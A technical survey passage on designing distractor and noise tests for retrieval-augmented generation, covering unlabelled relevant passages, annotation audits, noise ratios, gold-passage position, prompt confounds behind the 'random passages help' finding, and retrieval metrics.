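Suppose one distractor for the Willie Nelson question comes from an article about the film and mentions that Nelson wrote "On the Road Again" for it. The passage supports the right answer, but the test treats it as noise. A retriever that ranks it first gets no credit. A generator that reads it beside the gold passage has two sources for the answer, so the mixed condition becomes easier and the system looks more robust than it is. If the gold passage is absent and the generator answers "Honeysuckle Rose" from this one, the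 test counts this correct answer as a failure to abstain.

*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) describes a real case in which a user asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The retriever missed the gold document but returned another that contains the same passage word for word, explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose. The benchmark labels that second document irrelevant, so it scores a correct answer as an error and a refusal as correct.

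To find out how common this is, they ran four retrievers on 858 turns of conversation. When a retriever's top five results included no gold document, phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, judged whether those results still supported the core of the reference answer. The table gives each retriever's nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

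| Retriever | nDCG@10 | Turns with no gold document in the top five | Share of those turns where the results still held the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching, current turn only | 0.18 | 72% | 28% |
| Word matching, with conversation history | 0.44 | 35% | 45% |
| Word matching, with model-written query expansions | 0.55 | 23% | 68% |
| The same plus embedding search | 0.59 | 18% | 72% |

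The strongest retriever rarely misses the gold document, and when it does, it has usually found the answer elsewhere. A score based on the benchmark's labels therefore penalises better retrievers more. A second model labelled a sample of 250 contexts without seeing the benchmark's labels, and its labels showed the same trend, as did a reading test. On three of the retrievers, a small Qwen model correctly answered 62–67% of the questions where phi-4 had labelled the results as containing the answer, and 23–30% of those where phi-4 had labelled them as not containing it. Replacing the benchmark's labels with phi-4's changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of 258 comparisons between systems.

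### How often search results contain them

Testers usually draw distractors from unlabelled search results, and many of these turn out to be relevant. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) pooled the top ten results of 25 retrieval systems for 3,657 questions from two established retrieval benchmarks. They found 29,824 relevant passages that the benchmarks had not labelled, compared with 6,976 that were labelled. These unlabelled relevant passages made up 17.1% of a system's top ten on average, so a tester who removed only the labelled passages and used the rest as distractors would include one or two relevant passages per question. Counting the unlabelled passages they found as relevant also changed the rank of 20 of the 25 systems.

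Retrieval models are trained on similar passages. Each training question comes with "hard negatives", passages that a search ranked highly but that carry no relevance label. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to flag suspected false negatives, meaning hard negatives that are actually relevant, and then used the more expensive GPT-4o to re-examine the flagged cases. The counts below are the number of questions for which GPT-4o confirmed at least one false negative.

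| Training set | Hard negatives per question | Questions | With at least one false negative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web search) | 25 | 485,823 | 326,301 | 67% |
| FiQA (finance) | 15 | 5,500 | 1,833 | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 98.5 | 58,568 | 19,199 | 33% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 20 | 29,096 | 3,577 | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 20 | 84,516 | 4,756 | 6% |
| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 20 | 12,655 | 351 | 3% |

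The paper's text says 56% of MS MARCO questions had false negatives, which does not match the counts in its table. Both figures are shares of questions, not passages. If each affected MS MARCO question had one false negative among its 25 hard negatives, about 2.7% of the passages would be false negatives, but 42% of all affected questions had more than one. MS MARCO is probably the worst case because its human assessors looked at only a few passages per question. HotpotQA questions are more specific, so a second passage is less likely to answer them.

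### Matching the answer and testing for entailment

The simplest check is to discard every candidate that contains the reference answer as a string. It works for short answers such as names and dates, but it can discard usable distractors and keep relevant passages. For example, it discards a passage on the jazz standard "Honeysuckle Rose" that contains the answer to the Nelson question without supporting it. On the glucose question it would discard nothing, since the reference answer is an explanation that no passage repeats exactly.

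Amiraz and colleagues add a second filter for passages that give the answer in other words. They use a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The premise is the candidate passage, and the hypothesis is "the answer to {question} is {answer}" with the question and reference answer filled in. They exclude a passage if it contains the answer or implies the hypothesis. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage passes both filters because it doesn't contain *Honeysuckle Rose* or imply that it is the answer.

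People who train retrievers often handle false negatives by discarding the top-ranked or highest-scoring candidates. That would suit a distractor test poorly because it removes the passages most likely to mislead. The entailment filter can keep those passages because it uses the reference answer, but it tests only for that answer. If the song also featured in another film, a passage naming that film would answer the question correctly and still pass the filter. A passage with half of a two-part answer would probably pass too, and two such passages could together give the full answer.

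Kochergin and Konovalov's results suggest where to look for supposed distractors that contain the answer. For their third retriever, 41% of the unlabelled answers were in a passage that the benchmark's builders had collected as a hard negative for the same question. Another 19% were in the gold document of a different turn in the conversation, 14% in a near-copy of the gold document and 13% in another part of the gold page. Because answers can appear elsewhere on the gold page, Zhang and colleagues' method of taking the paragraphs on either side of the gold passage is safe only with the kind of answer check they apply. Near-copies are easy to find without a model. Kochergin and Konovalov flag a document if it contains at least 80% of the gold document's eight-word sequences, or if the two share most of their five-character sequences.

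### Auditing a sample

Filters make mistakes, so the next step is for a person or a model to read a sample of the passages that remain. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) did this in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* for LASAGNA, their framework for comparing RAG pipelines. Their experiments enlarge a corpus with documents that the benchmarks do not label as relevant to any test question, but some of these documents could still be relevant.

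The audit covered 100 document-question pairs, with 20 documents from each of five benchmarks. For half of the pairs, the researchers matched the document with the question that shared the most distinctive words with it, to make a false negative as likely as possible. For the other half, they picked a question at random. Claude labelled every pair.

| Label | Best-matching question (50 pairs) | Random question (50 pairs) | Total |
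|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partially relevant | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Not relevant | 42 | 49 | 91 |

All nine partially relevant pairs came from the two biomedical benchmarks. The researchers report a false-negative rate of 0% (95% confidence interval 0% to 0%) and conclude that it is below the 5% threshold they set in advance.

The interval is too narrow. They computed it by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the observed data, and any sample drawn from a set of zeros contains only zeros. A better method is to ask how high the true rate p could be and still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no false negatives in n pairs. That chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives the upper limit:

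$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The upper limit on the false-negative rate is 5.8% for the 50 best-matching pairs, above the 5% threshold. It is 3.0% for all 100 pairs, but half of those are random pairings that were unlikely to reveal a false negative. Only nine more best-matching pairs with no false negatives would have brought the first limit below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 such pairs in total.

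The choice of pairs is a more serious problem than their number. The researchers picked a document and then looked for its closest question, but even the closest question may be a poor match. False negatives matter most near the top of a question's search results, so a better audit would read the highest-ranked unlabelled passages for each question. The audited documents also came from the original 5,132-document corpus, not from the roughly 195,000 documents that the experiment later adds. In a corpus that large, a rate of one relevant document in 10,000 would mean about 20 unlabelled answers per question, and 50 random pairs would almost never include one.

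The study's own results also give some reason to doubt the zero. Answers stayed faithful to the retrieved text as the corpus grew, even though the gold passages fell in the rankings. Levy and colleagues suggest that other documents contained overlapping or paraphrased content that could support the answers. If so, some of the added documents are false negatives.

### How far to trust the auditor

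Levy and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single model annotator limits their result. The best-documented bias of such annotators, though, is toward calling passages relevant. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Portuguese-language retrieval dataset, reports this bias, and Ban and colleagues measured it on 700 expert-labelled pairs, where a single Llama model recognised 97.5% of the relevant passages but only 50.2% of the irrelevant ones. An annotator like that would be unlikely to report zero relevant passages by mistake, but it would be a bad filter for a distractor set because it would discard about half of the good distractors, probably the most confusing ones.

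A tester can measure an auditor's errors before relying on it. Kochergin and Konovalov gave their judges search results from unrelated conversations, with any gold documents removed, so almost every "yes" had to be a mistake. The larger Qwen model answered "yes" in none of 858 cases and phi-4 in 35, while four smaller models did so in 7% to 31%. In the opposite control, where the contexts did contain the gold documents, phi-4 rejected 59 of 858. If the LASAGNA auditor overlooked relevant passages at that rate, the upper limit for the 50 best-matching pairs would rise from 5.8% to about 6.2%.

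Using more than one judgment reduces these errors. Ban and colleagues had two copies of the Llama model argue about each passage, one starting from the position that it was relevant and the other that it was not. If the copies agreed within two rounds, the researchers accepted their label. Otherwise human annotators decided, which happened in only 3.5% of cases. The agreed labels were correct for 91.9% of the irrelevant passages and 98.4% of the relevant ones.

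*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), which has a corpus of about 500,000 synthetic company documents, uses three different search systems to find documents that might answer each question. A language model then votes three times on whether each document is "required", "valid" (relevant but not needed) or "invalid". The "valid" category is useful in a distractor test because it identifies passages that should count neither as evidence nor as noise. When the vote showed that a question's gold set was wrong, the benchmark's builders dropped the question. Later corrections go into new releases, so all systems tested on one release are scored against the same labels.

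### Confirming that the right answer has not changed

The last check applies to the finished set of passages. In *WINSYN*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) generate the emails of a simulated company and questions about its projects. They fix the reference answers first, then write emails consistent with them, and add the distractors last. Some distractors are routine messages, such as out-of-office replies and maintenance notices. Others are threads in which someone makes a mistake and a later email corrects it, or messages from another team whose project has a similar name, such as "Dashboard 2.0" beside "Reporting Dashboard". The pipeline keeps a distractor only if adding it would not change any reference answer. A model checks this for the correction threads and similar-project messages, while routine messages pass automatically.

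Automatic approval is reasonable for most questions but not all. One question type in the dataset asks what an employee should focus on today, and a notice that a system will be down could change the best answer.

This check catches distractors that have turned into counterfactual passages, such as a correction thread whose correction is unclear. It does not catch false negatives, because a passage that repeats the right answer leaves the answer unchanged. A tester can find these by running a model on the distractors alone and comparing the result with the no-context condition. If the model answers correctly only with the distractors, one of them probably contains the evidence. Kochergin and Konovalov's reading test works this way. Their Qwen model answered only 1% of the affected questions correctly without documents, though largely because the prompt told it to abstain.

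### Passages written by a language model

Distractors written by a language model need the same checks, and they can also be too similar to the gold passage. In *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, Sinha (2025) had four language models write hard negatives for training a retriever and measured their cosine similarity to the gold passages. The scores clustered near the maximum of 1, while passages found by search covered a much wider range. Sinha says the generated passages may border on false negatives.

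High similarity shows which passages to read first, but it does not prove that a passage is a false negative. A changed name or date may barely alter an embedding, so a near-copy could also be a counterfactual passage or a good distractor of the kind that Kachuee and colleagues write by changing several details at once. A set made only of near-copies would also be a narrow test. In Sinha's experiments, retrievers trained on the combined output of the four models had an average nDCG@10 of 0.292, compared with 0.359 for those trained on passages found by word matching. These results concern training, but a test built from the models' passages would also lack variety.

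The other fault concerns style. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets in which each human-written passage has a model-written version with the same meaning. They subtracted the model-written share of the top five results from the human-written share, giving higher ranks more weight. If model-written passages took ranks 1 and 3 and human-written ones took ranks 2, 4 and 5, the result would be about −0.02, a slight preference for model-written text.

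Five of the retrievers were trained on questions paired with relevant passages. Their scores were negative in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, and significantly so in 61. General-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without relevance labels gave mixed results. Contriever was one of those trained without labels. When the researchers trained it on MS MARCO's labels, its score on that dataset fell from +0.280 to +0.012. Passage length affected the size of the preference but not its direction.

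The proposed explanation for why retrievers favor model-written text is that relevant passages in the training data tend to be more fluent, as does model-written text, so the retriever learns to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. The direct link between fluency and retrieval scores is weak, with correlations of −0.02 to −0.03 between a passage's score and its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its wording is. The retrievers' vectors give stronger support, because the difference between relevant and irrelevant passages points in a similar direction to the difference between model-written and human-written ones.

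A model-written distractor could therefore outrank a human-written gold passage partly because of its style. If the real corpus contains model-written text, this is a weakness the test should expose. If it does not, the score penalizes the retriever for a problem it will not meet in use. To find out whether style affected the ranking, a tester can have the same model rewrite the gold passage, check that the answer has survived, and run the retrieval again. If the gold passage then regains its rank, style was the cause. Huang and colleagues also reduced the retriever's preference for this style, either by balancing the fluency of relevant and irrelevant passages in training or by removing the component associated with style from the retriever's vectors at search time.

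## Placing the distractors and running the test

A tester can add a distractor to a RAG system's corpus before the search, add it to the prompt after the search, or substitute it for a retrieved passage in the prompt. Researchers describe all three methods as tests of robustness to noise, but they test different parts of the system, and the same distractors can produce very different scores depending on the method.

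### Corpus, prompt or replacement

Suppose a retriever returns five passages for the Willie Nelson question, with the gold passage third, and the tester has four distractors about Nelson's songs in other films. If the tester adds the distractors to the corpus, three of them might outrank the gold passage and push it to sixth place, out of the prompt, or all four might rank below the fifth passage and leave the prompt unchanged. If the tester adds them directly to the prompt, the gold passage stays and the generator reads nine passages instead of five. If the tester replaces four of the five retrieved passages with the distractors, the prompt stays about the same length, but the gold passage may be among the four removed.

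Adding distractors to the corpus comes closest to real use, because collections grow and the retriever can reject the new text, but it gives the tester less control over how much noise the generator reads. *SafeRAG* (2025), a security benchmark for RAG systems, covers noise in the document collection, the retrieved passages and the passages left after filtering. The retriever missed about half of the noise added to the collection. A tester who changes the corpus should therefore record how many of the added passages reached the prompt. Otherwise a good score could mean either that the generator ignored the distractors or that it never received them.

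*RouteDRAG* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of addition on a system that answers questions about long documents with tables and figures. One test inserted pages from other documents before indexing, and the other appended content from other documents to the retrieved results. The paper calls the inserted pages "document distractors", but they are random passages in the usual sense. At the highest noise level, accuracy on the DocBench question set fell from 75.9% to 74.5% with the inserted pages and to 73.9% with the appended content. On a second set, MMLongBench-Doc, it fell from 53.8% to 51.3% with the inserted pages and to 52.3% with the appended content. The appended content lowered accuracy more on DocBench and the inserted pages more on MMLongBench-Doc, each by a point or less, so the results don't show that either method is harder in general.

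Replacement keeps the number of passages constant, but it removes evidence as well as other passages. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 500 SQuAD questions through a small RAG system and swapped each retrieved chunk, with a fixed probability, for a random chunk from the corpus. The table gives averages over four configurations. Hit@k is the share of questions for which at least one of the k retrieved chunks comes from the paragraph that holds the answer.

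| Chance of replacing each chunk | Hit@k | F1 | F1 divided by Hit@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.548 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.485 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.561 | 0.442 | 0.79 |

The retriever did the same work in every row, so the fall in Hit@k is a product of the procedure. If the tester replaces each chunk with probability p, and m of the retrieved chunks come from the right paragraph, the chance that at least one of them survives is

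$$1 - p^m$$

With one such chunk and p = 0.2, the chance that it survives is 0.8. One of Muthyam's configurations had a Hit@k of 0.850 without noise, so the expected value at 20% noise is 0.680. The measured value was 0.706. The small excess could be because the retriever sometimes found two chunks of the same paragraph, in which case the chance that at least one survives is 0.96.

F1 fell in almost the same proportion as Hit@k, so missing evidence could account for nearly all of the drop. The experiment shows the effect of a worse retriever, but it gives little information about whether irrelevant text distracts a generator that still has the evidence.

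A test that measures distraction by replacing passages with distractors has to keep the gold passage. In RGB, Chen and colleagues give every question five documents and vary how many lack the answer, so documents with the answer become scarcer as the noise rises. Most of ChatGPT's drop in accuracy on the English questions came at the last step, from 90% with three noisy documents to 76% with four. That step also leaves only one document with the answer instead of two, so losing the second document with the answer may matter as much as adding the fourth noisy one. Keeping one gold passage in every version, and filling the other places with either distractors or random passages, would remove this ambiguity.

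### What a noise ratio of 0.5 means

Researchers often state the amount of noise as a ratio, but they define the ratio differently. In *RouteDRAG*, the ratio ρ is relative to the passages already in the prompt. If the system retrieved K units, the researchers append ⌊ρK⌋ more, where the brackets mean rounding down. With K = 10 and ρ = 0.5 they add five, which makes one third of the prompt injected text. Apart from rounding, the injected share of the prompt is

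$$\text{share} = \frac{\rho}{1 + \rho}$$

*Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) defines the ratio as the share of passages in the prompt that are added distractors. To reach a share s, the tester adds Ks/(1 − s) passages to the K retrieved ones. The paper starts with five retrieved documents, so its levels of about 30%, 50% and 70% mean adding roughly two, five and twelve random documents. The table shows what a ratio of 0.5 would mean under four definitions if the system normally put ten passages in its prompt.

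| Definition | Passages in the prompt | Injected | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected ÷ originally retrieved (*RouteDRAG*) | 15 | 5 | 10 retrieved |
| Injected ÷ final total (*Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*) | 20 | 10 | 10 retrieved |
| Chance of replacing each passage (Muthyam) | 10 | 5 on average | 5 retrieved on average |
| Noisy share of a fixed set (RGB) | 10 | 5 | 5 that contain the answer |

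The RGB ratio counts every irrelevant passage, but the other three leave out those that the retriever returned on its own. For example, if one of the ten retrieved passages is gold and the other nine are irrelevant, a prompt with a *RouteDRAG* ratio of 0.5 has 14 irrelevant passages out of 15.

Rounding can also make the same ratio mean different things for different systems. One baseline in the *RouteDRAG* study retrieves three pages per question. The formula would add nothing to its prompt at ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but it would add two, four and six passages for a baseline that retrieves 20. A graph of accuracy against the ratio would make the first system look robust at ratios where it had received no noise.

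A plain count of distractors avoids the rounding problem, but the same count can be a large share of the passages for one question and a small share for another. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) gave a generator all the gold passages for questions that require two, three or four reasoning steps, with one gold passage per step, and then added a single distractor. Performance fell by more than 26% on the two-step questions and by about 14% on the others. One distractor is a third of the passages for a two-step question and a fifth for a four-step one, which may partly explain the difference. If testers publish the number of gold, retrieved and injected passages, and their lengths in tokens, readers can calculate whichever ratio they need.

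### Where the gold passage sits

Language models often make less use of a passage in the middle of a long prompt than of one near either end, an effect known as "lost in the middle". *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) tested three positions for the gold passage in prompts that began with the instruction and ended with the question. The table shows the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Natural Questions with 18 passages added. With the gold passage alone, the model scored 56.4%.

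| Position of the gold passage | With 18 distractors | With 18 random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the question | 37.8% | 55.9% |
| At the far end, after the instruction | 23.5% | 34.7% |
| In the middle | 18.0% | 29.8% |

Moving the gold passage changed the score by up to 20 points with distractors and up to 26 with random passages. When the gold passage was next to the question, the scores with distractors and with random passages differed by 18 points. If the gold passage's position varies between conditions, researchers could therefore mistake an effect of position for an effect of content.

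The effect is much smaller in short prompts. Iratni and colleagues used five passages per question and found an F1 of 0.636 with the relevant passages at the end, 0.621 at the beginning and 0.613 in the middle. The two studies also used different models and questions, so prompt length may not be the only reason for the smaller effect.

Always placing the gold passage next to the question makes results look better than they would in deployment, where the system does not know which passage is gold. A test can instead run every position and report each one, as *The Power of Noise* does, or choose a position at random and record it. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about long PDF documents, chooses random positions with a fixed seed, so every model reads the documents in the same order. The seed depends on both the question and the condition, so the document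 with the answer may sit in different places in the distractor and random versions of the same question. These differences should roughly cancel out over the benchmark's 270 questions, but they make small effects harder to detect. Using the same position in both versions would avoid this.

### Holding the prompt length fixed

Comparing distractors with random passages separates the effect of content from that of prompt length only if both prompts are equally long. Luo and colleagues therefore compare two or four distractor documents with the same number of random documents, which are distractors taken from other questions. Both groups come from the same selection process and have 10 to 40 pages per document, so they differ mainly in whether they share a subject with the question.

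Matching page counts does not fully equalize the amount of text. With two added documents, the median prompt had 84 pages in the distractor version and 86 in the random version, but the distractor version had 11% more characters. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in tokens remains and that they cannot completely separate its effect from that of the documents' subject. Their figures suggest the effect of the extra text is small. Adding four random documents lengthened the median prompt by about 246,000 characters and lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by 1.5 points. At that rate, the 28,000 extra characters in the distractor version would lower accuracy by about 0.2 points, while the measured accuracy gap between the two versions was 3 points.

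The number of passages can also affect performance even when their total length stays the same. *More Documents, Same Length* tested this with 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, where each question comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which hold the evidence. The study removed distractor paragraphs in stages, leaving 15, 10, 8 and finally only the supporting ones. At each stage it extended the remaining paragraphs with surrounding text from the same Wikipedia pages until the prompt was as long as the original, and it kept the evidence in similar positions. Most of the models did 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, although the Qwen2 models did about equally well at every stage.

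This is good evidence that many sources are harder to handle than a few long ones, but the design changes more than the number of documents. The added text sometimes comes from the gold page and may repeat the answer, which would make the versions with few documents easier. Testers using this method can run the checks for false negatives on the added text as well as on the distractors.

A prompt can also exceed the system's length limit. In one of Muthyam's noise-free runs, with five chunks of 120 tokens, the answer text reached the packed context for 81.8% of the questions, the highest rate in the study, but F1 was only 0.242, compared with 0.556 with three chunks. Muthyam suggests overload or truncation as possible causes. Truncation is plausible because the generator accepted at most 512 tokens and the question came after the passages, so any overflow may have cut off the question. An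 added distractor can have the same effect, and testers could then mistake the lower score for distraction. They can rule this out by saving the final prompt, after any trimming, and checking that it still contains the question and the gold passage.

### Do random passages improve answers?

Random passages work as a control for length only if they do not themselves change the answers, but Cuconasu and colleagues found in *The Power of Noise* that random passages can improve answers. Their main test placed the gold passage next to the question and added a growing number of passages drawn at random from 21 million Wikipedia passages. One question asked who owned the *Millennium Falcon*, the spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. With only the gold passage, which explains that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian, the model answered "Han Solo". With two random passages in front of it,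 one about a novelist and one about versions of Android, the model answered "Lando Calrissian".

On 10,000 questions, the seven-billion-parameter model MPT rose from 21.5% accuracy with the gold passage alone to 29.3% with four random passages added. Llama 2 fell from 56.4% to 48.6% with one random passage, then rose to 58.6% with 14. The small model Phi-2 gained less than two points at best, and Falcon, another seven-billion-parameter model, lost accuracy. The gains depended on the gold passage's position. Llama 2 lost accuracy whenever the gold passage was in the middle or far from the question.

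The best-known figure, a relative gain of up to 35%, comes from a more realistic test in which the prompt held retrieved passages instead of a known gold one. With four retrieved passages, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of the questions correctly, and adding 15 random Wikipedia passages raised this to 25.3%. Using Reddit posts instead raised it to 27.9%, and using sentences made of random words raised it to 26.3%. The researchers recommended retrieving three to five passages and filling the rest of the prompt with random ones. As a possible but not definitive explanation, they suggested that a model may concentrate its attention on too few tokens when the prompt is short. The entropy of the model's attention, a measure of how widely the attention is spread, tripled when they added random passages.

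The gain from adding random words is a reason for caution. Meaningless text cannot supply information, so the gain must come from some other change in how the model handles the prompt. Another reason is that the models scored low with the gold passage alone. Llama 2 failed on more than four questions in ten even though the passage contained the answer, which left room for almost any change to help.

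*Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) soon reported the opposite result. It sorted irrelevant documents by their similarity to the question and added documents from each level to the gold ones. At every level, a Mistral model's answers were less correct than with the gold documents alone. The model and question set differed from those in *The Power of Noise*, so the experiment showed that the gain was not universal but did not explain where it came from.

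*The Powerless Noise*, presented at the information retrieval conference SIGIR in 2026, explains most of the improvement from adding random passages. The researchers first repeated the original experiments with Llama 2 and MPT and confirmed the pattern. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 56.5% with the gold passage alone to 58.7% with 14 random passages added. They then examined the original test setup. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens and told the model to write "NO-RES" if no document held the answer. The software cut off every answer after 15 tokens. The prompt was also plain text, without the chat format the models were trained to expect.

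Under these conditions, Llama 3 showed an extreme version of the effect. Its accuracy rose from 14.6% with the gold passage alone to 68.7% with 12 random passages. The researchers read the outputs and found that 73.6% of the gold-only answers contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a note about extracting the answer, and that 98.5% of those were wrong. The other recent models they tested (Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5) gained nothing from random passages, even with the original prompt.

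The researchers then changed the conditions one at a time. The table shows the accuracy of the two Llama models with the gold passage alone and with 12 random passages added.

| Conditions | Llama 2, gold only | Llama 2, 12 random | Llama 3, gold only | Llama 3, 12 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15-token limit | 60.9% | 61.1% | 14.6% | 68.7% |
| Chat format added | 9.1% | 14.1% | 67.5% | 39.6% |
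| Chat format, 100-token limit | 54.7% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with a revised instruction | 81.3% | 79.0% | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Adding the chat format reversed the result for Llama 3, because the model began with a full sentence such as "The answer can be found in Document" and reached the 15-token limit before it gave the answer. Raising the limit to 100 tokens mostly fixed this problem. Llama 2 still gained 18 points from the random passages, and about half of its wrong gold-only outputs contained "NO-RES". For example, when asked who plays the doctor in *Sons of Anarchy*, it replied with the character's name followed by "NO-RES". The revised instruction dropped both the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option. Every model then scored above 80% with the gold passage alone, and adding 14 random passages lowered that score by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

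The original gain therefore came largely from an artificially weak baseline. Gold-only prompts led to placeholders, cut-off answers and unnecessary refusals more often than prompts with random passages did, so the extra text appeared to help. This also fits the finding that random words worked as well as real passages.

The researchers also examined compression, which is less clearly ruled out as a cause. *The Power of Noise* stored each model's weights in 4 bits to save memory. The reproduction found that MPT still gained from random passages at 16 bits, and the researchers concluded that compression was not the main cause. But Llama 2 at 16 bits scored 60.9% with the gold passage alone and at most 61.1% with any number of random passages, so its small gain in the original study may have depended on compression.

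Part of the original claim is still untested. The runs with new models and prompts all placed a known gold passage next to the question. The advice to fill prompts with random text rests on a more realistic test, which used retrieved passages that were not guaranteed to contain the evidence, and the new runs did not repeat it. That test had the same prompt faults, so the advice has lost most of its support, but a direct test under the revised conditions would settle whether it holds.

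The larger models' gains from random paragraphs in *More Documents, Same Length* need a different explanation, because that study did not use the same prompt. One possible explanation is that the random paragraphs replaced text that can mislead. With few documents, the study filled the prompt with more text from the gold pages, which is on the question's subject. With many random documents, unrelated paragraphs took up that space, so the models would do better even if random text were merely harmless.

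For recent models, then, random passages placed before the gold one have little effect, so they are a reasonable control for length. The evidence covers prompts with up to 14 short passages, but not other positions of the gold passage.

### Settings to fix and report

The history of the random-passage claim shows that a prompt or an output limit can affect results more than the distractors do. A tester should keep the following settings the same in every condition, except the one under study, and publish them with the scores.

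- **Entry point:** whether distractors go into the corpus, into the prompt or in place of retrieved passages, and whether the procedure can remove the gold passage.
- **Amounts:** the number and token length of gold, retrieved and injected passages, with the formula for any ratio.
- **Order:** the position of the gold passage for each question, and the random seed if the tester shuffled the passages.
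- **Prompt:** the full wording, including any instruction about abstaining, and whether the tester applied the model's own chat format.
- **Limits:** the longest input and output the system allows, and how many prompts and answers the software cut off.
- **Model settings:** the exact version, numerical precision, temperature and, for models that reason before answering, the amount of reasoning. In *MUDDLE*, two models ran at medium reasoning effort and the third without an explicit setting.
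- **Repeats:** the number of runs and the spread between them. When Muthyam repeated the 20% replacement test with three seeds, the standard deviation of F1 was about 0.01, so a difference of one point between two systems could be chance.

The reproduction also tried a prompt that told the model to reply "Unsure about answer" when it was not sure. With the gold passage alone, the five models scored 3 to 11 points lower than with the prompt that did not offer this option. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the option may not explain the whole drop. A tester who plans to include questions without a gold passage has to offer the option there, and should offer it in every other condition. Otherwise a drop caused by the more cautious prompt would look like an effect of the passages.

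A few dozen answers from the gold-only condition are worth reading before the full run, because placeholders, cut-off sentences and refusals are easy to spot by eye. A gold-only score far below what the model achieves elsewhere is a sign that something other than the passages is wrong.

A modest design needs eight prompts per question. One has no passages, and one has only the gold passage. Three combine the gold passage with four distractors, with the gold passage in a different one of the three positions each time, and three do the same with four random passages of matching length. With 500 questions, that makes 4,000 prompts per model, or 12,000 if the tester runs each prompt three times.

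## Scoring the retriever

That design tests only the generator, because the tester puts the gold passage into every mixed prompt by hand. When the distractors go into the corpus instead, the retriever has to find the gold passage among them. Most testers score the retriever with metrics from search engine research, which depend on where the gold passages rank.

### Recall, reciprocal rank and nDCG

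Recall@k is the share of a question's gold passages that appear in the top k results. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first gold passage, or 0 if the search returns none. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG@k, gives credit for each gold passage in the top k, with less credit at lower ranks, and divides the total by what a perfect ranking would earn:

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k\text{ of a perfect ranking}}$$

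Here rel_i is 1 if the passage at rank i is gold and 0 otherwise, though some benchmarks use finer grades. With one gold passage, a perfect ranking has a DCG of 1/log₂(2) = 1, so nDCG is 1/log₂(r + 1) when the gold passage is at rank r.

Suppose the retriever ranks the gold passage for the Willie Nelson question third. The tester then adds four distractors about Nelson's songs in other films, and all four rank above the gold passage, so it falls to seventh.

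| Metric | Gold passage at rank 3 | Gold passage at rank 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@5 | 1 | 0 |
| Recall@10 | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| nDCG@10 | 1/log₂(4) = 0.50 | 1/log₂(8) = 0.33 |

The effect of this fall on the answer depends on how many passages the generator reads. If it reads five, it no longer receives the evidence, and only recall@5 shows that directly. If it reads ten, it still receives the evidence, although reciprocal rank and nDCG have both dropped. These two metrics change most at the top of the list. A single distractor that pushes the gold passage from first to second cuts reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.5 and nDCG from 1 to 0.63, even though a generator that reads five passages would still receive the evidence. Testers should therefore report recall at the cut-off their system uses, along with any other metrics.

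If a question has two gold passages and the retriever ranks them 3rd and 7th, nDCG@10 is (0.50 + 0.33) / 1.63 = 0.51 and recall@5 is 0.5. For a HotpotQA question that requires both passages, a recall of 0.5 may be no better than 0.

### Scoring evidence against a foil

Unlike a fall from rank 3 to rank 7, a pairwise test can show which feature of the distractors lifted them above the gold passage. The tester gives the retriever a question, a document with the evidence, and a foil that looks like a good match but lacks the answer. The retriever passes if it scores the document with the evidence higher. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, and random scoring would give 50%.

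*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ColDeR, a benchmark of such pairs. It draws on Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts as a subject, a relation and an object. A template turns each fact into a question whose answer is the object, such as "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?" (Ubisoft). The researchers kept only facts stated in full in a single sentence, so they could move the evidence by moving that sentence. Each of the six tests has 250 questions.

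| Test | Document expected to score higher | Document it competes with | Which contain the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer presence | Opens with the evidence sentence | Opens with another sentence about the subject | First only |
| Position | Evidence at the start | Evidence at the end | Both |
| Literal match | Uses the question's form of a name | Uses another form, such as "United States" for "US" | Both |
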